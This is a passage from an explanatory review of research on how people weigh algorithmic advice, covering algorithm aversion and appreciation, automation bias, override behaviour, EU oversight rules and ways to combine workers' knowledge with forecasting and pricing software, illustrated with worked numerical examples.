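Logg, Minson and Moore reported what looks like the opposite result in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019). In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice, and then guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. The researchers truthfully told some participants that this was the average guess of people in an earlier study, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from such guesses.

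To measure how far people moved, the researchers used the weight on advice,

$$\frac{\text{second guess} - \text{first guess}}{\text{advice} - \text{first guess}}.$$

Zero means a person ignored the advice, and one means she adopted it completely. The average was 0.45 for advice from the algorithm and 0.30 for advice from people. Someone whose first guess was 143 pounds would typically have moved to 152 after the algorithm's advice and to 149 after advice from people.

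People also preferred algorithms when forecasting the popularity of songs and predicting who would find whom attractive. Logg and colleagues asked other researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and those researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

A difference in design explains much of the conflict with the 2015 experiments. Logg and colleagues compared an algorithm with other people, while most of the participants in the 2015 experiments compared it with themselves. People discount almost any advice in favour of their own opinion, so they can prefer an algorithm to a stranger and still prefer their own judgment to both. In a later experiment with 403 participants, Logg and colleagues asked some people to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, and the preference for the algorithm weakened.

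Whether people appear to favor or reject an algorithm also depends on how the experiment has them answer. A person who gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 is using it a good deal, but she trusts her own guess slightly more and would presumably choose it if she had to pick one. The same opinion of the algorithm would then count as appreciation in an experiment that measures weight and as aversion in one that forces a choice.

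Participants in the weight-guessing experiment also never saw the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues point out that in the 2015 experiments, people who had not seen the model or the human make forecasts chose the model more often. Later papers have often cited those experiments as evidence that people generally dislike algorithms, but their finding was about how people respond after seeing an algorithm err.

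People appreciated algorithmic advice but still gave it too little weight. When advice is a single random person's guess, it is usually sensible to average it with one's own, which gives it a weight of 0.5. This advice combined 415 guesses and deserved much more weight, yet even the people who thought it came from an algorithm moved less than halfway from their first guess towards the advice.

### Too much faith in oneself

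People can give an algorithm too little weight because they think poorly of it or because they overrate their own judgment. The remedy depends on the cause, since proving that the algorithm is accurate won't help much in the second case.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) studied fact-checking with AI. People responded too little when the AI was confident, more because they overestimated the precision of their own information than because they underestimated the AI.

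Dargnies and colleagues found similar evidence in an experiment on hiring, summarised in the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*. The 754 managers in the study could choose candidates themselves or leave the choice to an algorithm. Telling managers how well they had done at hiring raised the share who delegated from 34% to 50%. In the 2015 experiments, seeing their own forecasts fail had done little to make participants favour the model. Those participants saw one error at a time and had to judge their overall performance themselves, so an explicit overall verdict may be harder to dismiss. Similarly, Zara's managers followed the software more only after their screens showed a score they could compare with an earlier one.

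Other experiments in the special issue varied participants' pay or the description of the algorithm. When Greiner and colleagues asked people to estimate Airbnb prices, participants relied more on algorithmic advice if their pay depended on performance. They also relied on it more if the researchers described the algorithm as incorporating human expertise, especially when pay was fixed. Bockstedt and Buckman found that people were more open to AI help when poor performance meant losing money than when good performance meant gaining it. In a simulated financial market, Kormylo and colleagues found that any initial aversion to algorithms faded quickly.

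Aversion to algorithms is real but depends heavily on the circumstances, so a company whose staff reject good recommendations shouldn't assume that they dislike algorithms as such.

### One weight for every case

Employees need to judge which recommendations to trust more than they need the right general level of trust. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, argue that people are bad at this because they tend towards "naïve advice-weighting", which means averaging their own prediction with the algorithm's, using about the same weights whether or not they know anything useful.

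Suppose the algorithm forecasts sales of 100 crates, the planner thinks 140, and she gives both numbers equal weight. Her answer is 120.

| Final forecast | If her information is real and sales are 140 | If it is noise and sales are 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's, 100 | 40 too low | correct |
| Her own, 140 | correct | 40 too high |
| Average, 120 | 20 too low | 20 too high |

The decision-maker behaves the same way whether her information is real or noise, so she follows the algorithm too closely in the first case and not closely enough in the second. A researcher who saw only the second case would diagnose algorithm aversion, and one who saw only the first would diagnose the opposite.

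Changing the weight doesn't solve the problem. Let $w$ be the weight on her own forecast and $p$ the share of cases in which her information is real. Her mean squared error is

$$40^2\left[p(1-w)^2 + (1-p)w^2\right],$$

which is smallest when $w = p$. If her information is real in one case out of five, equal weights give an error of 400, worse than the 320 she would get by always accepting the algorithm's forecast. The best constant weight, 0.2, lowers it to 256. If she could tell the two kinds of case apart, the error would be zero. Halving all the British manufacturers' increases had the same limit, because it shrank the good ones along with the bad.

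Averaging also treats two parts of the planner's forecast alike. Perhaps she reached 140 by expecting 110 in an ordinary week and adding 30 for a festival. The algorithm probably forecasts ordinary weeks better than she does, but it doesn't account for the festival. The sensible forecast is then 130, the algorithm's 100 plus her 30. Averaging removes half of her festival adjustment and keeps half of her error about the ordinary week.

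*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model of a related problem. In the model, the effect of an AI's help depends partly on how much its recommendation adds to what the person already knows. For example, a planner and an algorithm may both expect high sales because both have seen last month's figures. If the planner treats their agreement as independent confirmation, she counts the same evidence twice. This error is correlation neglect, the term used in the paper's subtitle.

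### Telling people what the algorithm uses

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* reports three online experiments. In the first, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's prediction for each. They tended to give the algorithm's prediction the same weight for every product, which raised their prediction errors by 20% to 61%.

The second experiment tested feature transparency, which means telling people which inputs the algorithm uses, without necessarily explaining how it combines them. A company can therefore do this even when nobody understands how its software works. Participants became better at judging when and how to depart from the algorithm, and their prediction error fell by 25%.

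In the third, the researchers tried to stop people from averaging at all. They encouraged participants to start from the algorithm's number and use only their private information to decide how far to move from it, as in the calculation that gave 130. This reduced prediction error by 34%. The two reductions come from separate experiments, so they can't be added.

The European grocer's planners adjusted for discounts and weather when the forecast already covered both. A list of the forecast's inputs might have helped them see this and look instead for something it left out, such as a competitor's closing.

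However, a system that lists "local events" among its inputs may still have missed a particular festival, and a busy planner would learn very little from a list of 300 inputs. The participants were also online volunteers who forecast 20 products, and a planner with thousands of products and years of habit may respond less to such a list.

Transparency doesn't necessarily make people like an algorithm more. In the hiring experiment, it had little effect on whether job seekers accepted algorithmic hiring. In the demand experiments, it helped people choose their overrides better, which might raise or lower adherence. A planner who learns that the software doesn't account for festivals should override it more often in festival weeks.

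### Experience can help and hurt

An experienced worker should be better at spotting a bad recommendation, but she may also be more attached to her own methods. *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience* (Allen and Choudhury, 2022) studied corporate IT support workers who solved some problems by hand and others with an algorithmic tool. The tool's benefit rose with experience and then fell. Only workers with moderate experience did significantly better with it than without it.

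Suppose the tool solves 80 out of 100 problems correctly. A new worker accepts every answer and gets 80 right. A colleague with a few years' experience corrects 10 of the 20 errors but replaces 3 good answers with wrong ones, so she gets 87 right. A veteran corrects 15 errors but replaces 25 good answers with wrong ones, so she gets only 70 right, the worst result of the three, even though she is the best at recognising the tool's mistakes.

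Interviews suggested that the most experienced workers rejected advice because they felt more accountable for any harm it might cause. This motive differs from pride, and a firm could address it by making clear who is responsible when a recommendation turns out badly.

Logg and colleagues also found that national security professionals who regularly make forecasts relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. *Algorithm Aversion* cites a 1986 experiment in which knowledge of the subject also made people rely less on a forecasting rule and perform worse.

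At work the pattern is less consistent. The Japanese vending company's best performers were the most likely to ignore the algorithm, but the more experienced ride-hailing drivers were more likely to follow theirs. What people learn on the job probably matters more than how long they have worked. A support worker who remembers the few times a tool caused trouble and a driver who has seen an algorithm's advice work will draw different conclusions, even if they have equal experience.

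### When there is no time to disagree

Rejecting a recommendation usually takes effort, because the person has to work out something better. In *Algorithm Reliance, Fast and Slow*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider used a laboratory experiment to test how this effort affects service workers. Participants were more willing to follow an algorithm's advice when customers arrived faster and when the algorithm was better.

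Busy people do not always follow the software, though. The overloaded hotel managers mostly left their old prices in place, which counted as rejecting the advice. People under pressure seem to lean towards whatever is easiest, which was accepting the advice in the laboratory but leaving prices alone at the hotels.

A rise in adherence during a busy week is weak evidence of growing trust. People under pressure may accept bad advice along with the good.

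### A supervisor who never finds out

Even a calm and unbiased person may fail to learn whether to trust an algorithm. This can happen to the supervisor in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, who sees whether the machine was right only when she acts.

Suppose a factory makes 100 metal castings, 20 of which have hidden cracks. A scanner correctly judges 80% of both the cracked and the sound castings, and an experienced supervisor judges 70% correctly. The two make their mistakes independently. The factory can check a casting only by cutting it open, and it gets no feedback on those it ships.

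If the supervisor follows the scanner, she cuts open the 32 castings it marks as cracked and finds that 16 are cracked and 16 are sound. The scanner was right about half of these castings and her private opinion was right about 70% of them, so she seems to be the better judge and starts to rely on herself. She then cuts open the 38 castings she thinks are cracked, of which 14 are cracked and 24 are sound.

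| Who decides which castings to cut | Castings cut | Scanner right | Supervisor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 32 | 50% | 70% |
| Supervisor | 38 | 80% | 37% |

This time the scanner looks much better, so she returns to it, and its record gets worse again. Whoever chooses which castings to cut looks bad, because cutting reveals their false alarms but not the sound castings they correctly left alone. She could go on switching for years. Each change of mind follows from what she has seen, not from an aversion to the scanner. Her error is to treat the castings she cut as typical of all of them.

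The problem is less serious for demand planners, who can compare the two forecasts with the same sales figures if their company records both forecasts. It is worse for Boston's inspectors, because an inspector who skips a restaurant on the algorithm's list does not find out what was in its kitchen. She can therefore keep her low opinion of the list however good it is. Visiting a few of the skipped restaurants at random would give her a fairer test, and the supervisor could similarly cut open a few castings that neither she nor the scanner suspected.

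## Why people accept bad recommendations

Automation bias can lead people to follow a wrong instruction (an error of commission) or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission). A factory that never cuts open the castings nobody suspected can't learn how often its supervisor was wrong to agree with the scanner.

Suppose a typing error makes a shop's software recommend 400 cases of tinned tomatoes instead of 40. A manager who approves the order without reading the quantity makes an error of commission. Now suppose the stock records include 24 cartons of milk that never arrived, so the software recommends no order. A manager who works through the recommendations on her screen and never looks at the empty shelf makes an error of omission. She could catch the first mistake by reading the quantity on the screen, but she would have to check the shelf to catch the second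 because the screen shows no sign of a problem.

### A flight simulator with a faulty assistant

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), an experiment with 80 students. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, describes what is evidently the same experiment in more detail. Each student flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They followed a moving target with a joystick and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

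The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students who had only the instruments missed 3%. Those with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the gauges or map contradicted every one. Of the 39 students in this part of the analysis, nine followed all six wrong instructions and only one followed none.

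Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 events on average, compared with 83.7 for the students without it. They got about 11.2 more right on the 88 ordinary events and about 6.2 fewer right on the other 12. The aid was therefore worth having if every event mattered equally. If a mistake on one of the 12 had been more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, the students would have been better off without the aid.

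The students underrated the aid. It announced 94% of events and gave correct instructions 94% of the time, but they estimated both figures at about 82%. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors, though they were asked about this after the flights and may have been looking for an explanation for their errors.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes in a simulator, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Nearly all of them shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, although the researchers had reminded them before the flight of five other signs of an engine fire. Afterwards, the pilots said that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

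### Attention and workload

Someone who follows a wrong instruction may never have looked at the gauge, or may have looked and trusted the aid more. In their review of earlier experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) attribute both kinds of error largely to attention. People monitor a machine less closely when other tasks compete for their attention. In the simulator, the joystick needed constant attention and the gauges were nearly always normal, so the gauges were the obvious thing to neglect once the aid was monitoring them. But the students with the aid did not follow the target significantly better, so any attention they saved brought little measurable benefit.

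Parasuraman and Manzey also conclude that both experts and beginners make these errors, and that training and instructions do not prevent them. A second experiment in Skitka's report, with 144 students in 48 pairs and 48 one-person crews, mostly supports this. Neither adding a second person nor displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction made a significant difference to either error. Students who had learned about the two errors beforehand followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

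This is what we would expect if attention is the problem. A student who knows that instructions can be wrong can check each one as it appears, but when the aid gives no instruction, nothing reminds her to look. The British retailer's forecasters had far more to watch than the students, and a warning about automation bias would not have given them more time.

### The overrides nobody made

Skitka and her colleagues knew which instructions were wrong because they had planted them, but a company usually doesn't know which of its software's recommendations are wrong. The software may record that a manager changed 60 recommendations and accepted 940, but not which of the 940 she should have changed. An accepted order looks the same in the log whether she checked it carefully or approved the whole page at once.

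Sales figures alone are not enough to identify automation bias. If the software forecasts 100 crates, the planner leaves the forecast alone and the shop sells 130, the forecast was too low. But the planner showed automation bias only if she had evidence of that at the time. She would have had such evidence if a poster in the shop window advertised a festival, but not if the extra sales came from an unexpected coach party.

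Bad overrides therefore tend to be easier to find in field studies than bad acceptances. In a partial exception, Choi and colleagues also counted bad acceptances in their study of car-parts managers, but they did not establish what the managers could have known at the time.

A company can measure the problem by planting errors of its own. Suppose it inserts 50 wrong recommendations at random and a manager catches 30 of them, or 60%. If she also corrected 90 genuine errors in the same period, there were probably about

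$$\frac{90}{0.6} = 150$$

genuine errors, and about 60 got past her. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Almost anyone who reads an order for 400 cases instead of 40 will notice it, but an order for 48 is another matter. The company also has to stop the planted orders before they reach a supplier, and to plant few enough that managers don't start checking more carefully than usual.

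Audits avoid these difficulties but take longer. An experienced employee can redo a random sample of decisions using only the information available at the time. She should not see the recommendation, because she might defer to it too. Adding a second student did not reduce errors in Skitka's pairs, where both students saw the same aid. If 2% of accepted recommendations are bad, an audit of 500 would find about ten on average. The audit should also include products for which the software recommended nothing, or it will miss errors of omission.

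Working speed is a poor substitute for either test. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises a field experiment by Zhang and Narayandas (2025) at a meal-delivery platform, where customer-service agents replied faster when AI suggested answers. Customers' mood also improved more, so the suggestions were useful on average, although they helped less when a customer was trying to escalate a complaint. But an agent can reply faster because she types less or because she checks less, and a company can't tell which from the response time.

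### Can better software make people less careful?

Checking a recommendation takes effort, and the better the software, the less often that effort pays off. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models this with a recruiter who either accepts an AI's recommendation or studies the application herself. In the model, studying it always gives the right answer. If a right decision is worth 1 to her, studying costs $C$, and she thinks the AI is right with probability $P$, she studies the application only if

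$$1 - P > C.$$

Suppose $C$ is 0.2. If the AI is right 75% of the time, she studies every application and makes no mistakes. If it is right 85% of the time, she accepts every recommendation and is wrong in 15% of cases. The better AI leads to worse decisions, although she is acting sensibly given the effort that studying takes. Dell'Acqua also shows that algorithm aversion can only improve decisions in this model, because underestimating the AI makes people study more applications. That result depends on the assumption that studying always reveals the truth.

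He then tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 applications for a job that required mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had measured mathematical skills, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters had no AI. The others had an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and he told them roughly how accurate it was. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The main analysis covers each recruiter's last 32 applications, after a practice period, and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

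| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Right decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent much longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, who took about as long as recruiters with no AI. The clearest effect was therefore that the weaker AI made people work longer. Dell'Acqua found no significant difference between the two AI groups in how often recruiters clicked to reveal more information.

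The difference in correct decisions, 75% against 74%, could easily be chance. When Dell'Acqua also considered recruiters' confidence in each decision, the group with the weaker AI did better, though the result was of borderline statistical significance. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the weaker AI's benefit.

The averages also imply, roughly, where the mistakes came from. For every 100 applications, recruiters with the 85% AI accepted about 7 of its 15 wrong recommendations and overruled about 18 of its 85 right ones. Recruiters with the 75% AI seem to have accepted only one or two of its 25 wrong recommendations, but overruled about 23 of the right ones. (It is surprising that they caught so many, since recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time, so this estimate needs caution.)

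Recruiters probably did let more errors through when the AI was better, as Dell'Acqua predicted. But they lost more by rejecting good recommendations than by accepting bad ones. Accepting everything from the 85% AI would have beaten both groups by about ten percentage points. A company with these results would have little reason to buy the weaker AI, unless its recruiters knew things about applicants that the experiment left out.

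### Showing people where to look

Explanations might help people find a recommendation's errors without taking longer. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested this at a Siemens electronics factory in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. Each worker inspected 200 pictures of products, and the total of 9,600 assessments implies that there were 48 workers. They had a picture of a faultless product for comparison and an AI score for the likelihood of a defect. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap that coloured the part of the picture where the AI had located a possible fault.

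The researchers repeated the experiment with 113 American radiologists, who each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays.

| | Right AI predictions followed | Wrong AI predictions overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 93.5% | 86.4% |
| Factory workers, score and heatmap | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 57.7% |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 82.1% | 50.8% |

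Heatmaps helped the factory workers follow good predictions and reject bad ones. The workers missed 7% of the defective products with a heatmap and 18% without one. They took about five seconds per picture either way.

Accepting wrong predictions was probably the smaller part of the problem here too. If the AI is wrong about 6 products out of 200, then at the rates in the table, a worker with only the score would accept about one of those errors but overrule nearly 13 correct predictions. With a heatmap, she would accept almost none of the errors and overrule about three correct predictions. The AI alone would make six mistakes, which is fewer than the worker would make with only the score but more than she would make with a heatmap.

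For radiologists, heatmaps increased agreement with the AI whether it was right or wrong. The heatmaps still helped on balance, because radiologists with and without them found 90.4% of the lesions, but those with heatmaps raised fewer false alarms. The results may have differed for factory workers because they could compare the coloured spot with the same spot on the faultless product, while radiologists had no picture of the same patient's healthy lungs. Senoner and colleagues did not test this explanation.

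Sometimes inconsistencies in an algorithm's output can alert people to a bad recommendation. The special issue also describes an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which people and algorithms evaluated loan applications together. The researchers tested four situations, varying how much information the decision required and whether the algorithm's reasons were visible. In all four, people and algorithm together did better than either alone. The benefit was significantly larger when reviewers used inconsistencies in the algorithm's output as a reason to override it.

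A reviewer might see a low-risk rating beside a list of reasons that mostly count against the applicant. She can notice this inconsistency without knowing whether the applicant will repay. It gives her a reason to treat that case differently rather than give the algorithm the same weight every time, which leads people to follow it too closely when it is wrong. But if the applicant's income is wrong in the data, the rating and the reasons may agree and both be wrong.

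### When two are better than one

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments for *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people or AI alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

The experiments on students, recruiters and inspectors can be compared in the same way. The figures for inspectors and radiologists are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty cases and the share of normal cases they judged correctly.

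| | People alone | Machine alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the simulator | 84% | 88% | 89% |
| Recruiters, 75% accurate AI | 72% | 75% | 75% |
| Recruiters, 85% accurate AI | 72% | 85% | 74% |
| Factory workers, score only | not tested | 95.6% | 88.6% |
| Factory workers, score and heatmap | not tested | 95.6% | 96.3% |
| Radiologists, score only | not tested | 82.2% | 79.1% |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | not tested | 82.2% | 83.8% |

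Students with the aid could have scored much higher, close to 100, if they had followed it on the 88 events it got right and relied on the instruments for the 12 it got wrong. Students without the aid responded correctly to nearly all of those 12.

Choosing when to disagree is the hard part. In a yes-or-no decision, overriding helps only if the person is right in more than half of the cases where she overrides. Recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI were right roughly 30% of the time when they overrode it, and recruiters with the 75%-accurate AI about half the time, so neither group did better than its AI. People who are good at a task are probably better at recognising a machine's mistakes, which would explain the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found. It also fits the car-parts merchants' success with new parts.

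### What the law asks of overseers

European law increasingly relies on people to catch these mistakes. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. High-risk uses include recruitment and some kinds of worker management, but generally not ordering stock or pricing clothes. These duties were postponed in 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. The EU Platform Work Directive, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026, covers people such as couriers and ride-hailing drivers. Platforms must evaluate how their automated decisions affect workers at least every two years,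 and give trained staff the authority to override those decisions. Only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account.

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people often cannot provide the oversight such rules assume. A rule that requires oversight may make a bad algorithm seem acceptable and shift the blame for its errors to the employee who was supposed to catch them. Skitka's results support his doubts about Article 14's requirement that people be aware of automation bias, since learning about the bias reduced errors of commission but left errors of omission unchanged. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) finds that judges often override algorithmic risk scores, but that few studies establish when this improves their decisions.

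A human presence can also reassure people more than it should. In Yang and colleagues' (2025) field experiment on investment advice, which the special issue summarises, customers were more willing to take an AI's advice when a human adviser was involved, although the adviser did not improve the advice. Customers benefited because the advice was worth taking, but the same reassurance would have hurt them if the advice had been bad.

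One reply to Green is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. If a platform closes a courier's account, he needs someone who has to explain the decision and can reverse it. That person is accountable for the result even if she is no better than the software at judging accounts in general. Reviewing an appeal is also easier than routine monitoring, because the appeal points her to one case out of thousands and the courier can tell her what the data left out, such as an app crash that made him miss his deliveries.

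People appeal only against decisions that hurt them, and only if they notice. For example, a job applicant whom a recruiter wrongly invites to an interview has no reason to complain, and nobody appeals against a stock order that is too large.

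## Ways to use workers' knowledge without unrestricted overrides

Nobody appeals against a stock order that is too large, so a company that wants to use its planners' knowledge has to collect it before the order ships. Unrestricted overrides collect that knowledge, but they also let in guesses and habits. A company can filter overrides, as Huelden and colleagues did at Zalando, or limit how far people may change a number. The designs below instead mostly change what the company asks of people.

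| What the person provides | What the company does with it | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| An adjustment for what the software can't see | Feeds it into the forecast | Experiments with students and online workers |
| A forecast | Corrects it and computes the order | Eight experiments |
| Her past decisions | Trains a model to copy them | Eight-day field experiment |
| Decisions on selected cases | Automates the other cases | Simulation |
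| Partial adherence to advice | Changes the advice | Theory and simulation |
| A final decision, after reading an AI's reasons | Carries it out | Classroom game |

### Asking only for the adjustment

When a planner knows about a festival that the algorithm doesn't account for, her forecast combines that knowledge with her own estimate of an ordinary week, which is probably worse than the algorithm's. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, therefore suggest asking her how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information it doesn't use, instead of asking for a whole forecast. Either way, the algorithm uses her answer as an input and produces the final forecast.

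If the planner were perfectly consistent, the software could work out her adjustment by subtracting an ordinary week's sales from her forecast. Ibrahim and colleagues prove that asking her for the forecast or the adjustment would then give equally accurate predictions. But a planner who looks at the same sales history twice may expect 105 crates on one day and 115 on another, and the subtraction would include that difference in the adjustment for the festival.

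Suppose local events change weekly sales by an amount with a variance of 400. The planner's estimates of these events have an error variance of 100, and her reading of the sales history adds random error with a variance of 225. If her answer contains noise with variance $n$ and the software gives it the best possible weight, the remaining variance is

$$\frac{400n}{400+n}.$$

The remaining variance is 179 when the company asks for a forecast ($n$ = 325) and 80 when it asks for the adjustment ($n$ = 100). Which one it asks for would matter much less if she were bad at judging the events. If those estimates had an error variance of 900, the remaining variance would be 295 with the forecast and 277 with the adjustment.

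Ibrahim and colleagues derive the same pattern more generally. Asking people for the adjustment helps more when they make large random errors in using data the algorithm also uses, and less when those errors are in using their own information. Their experiments with students and online workers supported both predictions.

A planner can answer this question well only if she knows what the software already includes. Otherwise she may count a discount twice, as the European grocer's planners did, so a company should show her the list of inputs that *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* recommends when it asks the question. She can also exaggerate her answer. If the software gives her answers a weight of 0.8 and she wants 30 extra crates, she can enter 38. The students and online workers in these experiments had no shop to keep stocked, so the results are weak evidence about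 how honestly a sales manager would answer.

### From a forecast to an order

Even a manager with a good forecast can place a bad order. Flicker (2025), in *Managerial Insight and “Optimal” Algorithms*, studied the newsvendor problem, in which a shop must order once before it knows demand, like a newsagent buying the morning's papers. If each unit the shop runs short costs it $c_u$ in lost profit and each unsold unit costs it $c_o$, the best order $q$ satisfies

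$$P(\text{demand} \le q) = \frac{c_u}{c_u + c_o}.$$

People find it hard to choose how much to order, partly because they are too sure of their demand forecasts. In the experiments in *Overconfidence in Newsvendor Orders*, this overconfidence explained almost a third of ordering mistakes. With Flicker's method, FIND, the manager provides only a forecast. The method uses her past forecasts to turn the new one into a corrected range of possible demand, with a probability for each level. Software can then use these probabilities to compute the order.

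A simplified example shows the steps. A manager forecasts 140 crates for a festival week. In past weeks when she forecast about 140, sales averaged 120, with a standard deviation of 15. The shop earns €6 on each crate it sells and loses €2 on each one left over, so it should order enough to meet demand in 6/(6 + 2), or 75%, of such weeks. If demand follows a normal distribution, that means

$$120 + 0.67 \times 15 \approx 130 \text{ crates}.$$

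Without her forecast, the software would predict average sales of 100 with a standard deviation of 25, and would order 117. The table compares average profit, assuming her past record is a good guide.

| Who sets the order | Crates | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Software without her forecast | 117 | €665 |
| Manager, ordering what she forecasts | 140 | €675 |
| Software, using her corrected forecast | 130 | €682 |

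Correcting a manager's optimism isn't enough if she still places the order herself, because she may also underestimate how much sales vary. If she knew that sales would average 120 but believed the standard deviation was only 5, she would order 123 and earn about €5 less than the software's order would.

In eight experiments, FIND did better than every other ordering method Flicker tested, including letting people place the order directly. In the last four, participants received hints about demand as images, colours and tones, and FIND worked as well as it did with numbers. Managers often notice things that don't come as numbers, such as how busy a street looks.

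According to Grantome, a database of research grants, the project gave participants a noisy signal about upcoming demand, so they always had some useful information. A real manager may have none. FIND should still work for such a manager if it has enough of her past forecasts, because forecasts unrelated to sales would hardly change the order.

A new manager has no past forecasts for the software to learn from. The method can correct steady exaggeration, but a manager's old record becomes misleading if she finds out that the software takes 20 crates off her forecasts and she starts adding 20 to compensate. Rare events are a more serious problem. Suppose she forecasts zero because she hears that the manufacturer is recalling the drink. If she has forecast zero only twice before and was wrong both times, the software would order stock that the shop can't sell. The shop still needs a way for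 her to stop the order.

A manager also can't use a forecast to challenge what the algorithm is optimizing for. If she thinks a delivery plan creates too much work on Saturdays, she needs to see other plans. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes how Lian and colleagues (2025) let officials explore thousands of nearly optimal sets of starting times for San Francisco's schools and weigh transport costs against other aims. The new timetable saved $5 million a year. This approach suits one large decision with many interested parties, but a shop manager can't compare thousands of plans for every week's order.

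### A model of each salesperson

Some of what workers know is easier to learn from their decisions than by asking them. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer's *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions* examines an American retailer of aluminium and steel whose salespeople set a price for each client's request. The researchers trained a separate model on each salesperson's past prices, using information the salesperson could see at the time, such as the cost of the metal, the size of the order and who the client was. They left out whether the client had accepted the price, so each model learned only to predict what the salesperson would charge.

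Like the rule that copied the supermarket managers' ordering, a model that copies a salesperson's pricing has the advantage of consistency. Suppose a client would accept a price that includes a $200 profit 80% of the time, $300 60% of the time and $400 40% of the time. The average profits per quote are $160, $180 and $160. A salesperson who asks for $200 in the morning and $400 in the afternoon earns an average of $160, while a model that always asks for $300 earns $180. But suppose the afternoon client had told her that the job was urgent, and had a 90% chance of accepting $400. Her price would then earn an average of $360 from that client, more than the $300 the model would earn even if the client were certain to accept its price.

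In the field experiment, the retailer showed salespeople the price from their own model for some quotes, chosen at random. They could accept it, adjust their price or ignore it. Over eight business days and more than 2,000 quotes, profit per product requested was $10.95, or 11%, higher when salespeople saw the model's price. The recommendations seem to have raised profit by pulling salespeople's prices towards the model's.

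The gain came to just over $26,000. For their yearly figure of more than $1.4 million, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer appear to assume that salespeople would see a recommended price for every quote and that the effect would last. Eight days is too short to tell whether it would last, because salespeople may give the recommendations less attention once they are used to them, or learn to price more consistently without them.

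The experiment left salespeople free to override every price. To estimate what would happen without that freedom, the researchers simulated which quotes clients would accept. Using the model's price every time raised expected profit by 4.9% compared with the salespeople's prices. A hybrid, in which another model decided whether the salesperson or the model that copied her pricing should price each quote, raised it by 7.8%. In the hybrid, salespeople priced the more complex quotes, such as those with many items or metal that needed processing.

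The 11% figure for salespeople with full discretion and the 7.8% figure for the hybrid don't establish which arrangement does better, because one comes from an experiment and the other from a simulation that depends on assumptions about clients. The retailer could find out by randomly assigning quotes to the two arrangements.

The model also copies bad habits, such as giving old clients too large a discount. A salesperson's pay scheme may have influenced her prices too. If she knows that her quotes will train her replacement, she has a new reason to consider more than the client when she sets them.

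Loss of skill would take longer to show. If the hybrid priced all the simple quotes, new salespeople would have to start with the hardest ones, and the retailer would soon have few recent human prices to update the models with. But people and software can also learn from each other. The special issue's introduction summarises work by Te'eni and colleagues (2025), in which people and a model classified messages from cybersecurity forums, exchanged feedback, and both improved over eight rounds. A metals retailer could let salespeople price some routine quotes before showing them the model's price.

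### Sending planners only the cases where they help

Zalando's managers had to propose a discount before the filter could reject it. A company saves more of its employees' time if it decides in advance which cases they should review. Christina Imdahl's slides describe such a system for planners, based on a 2022 working paper with Schmidt and Hoberg, *Sustained Learning Under Algorithm-Driven Automation*. Software predicts which orders a planner's adjustment would probably improve, holds those for the planner, and sends the rest out automatically. The aim is to reduce planners' workload and perhaps prevent some bad overrides.

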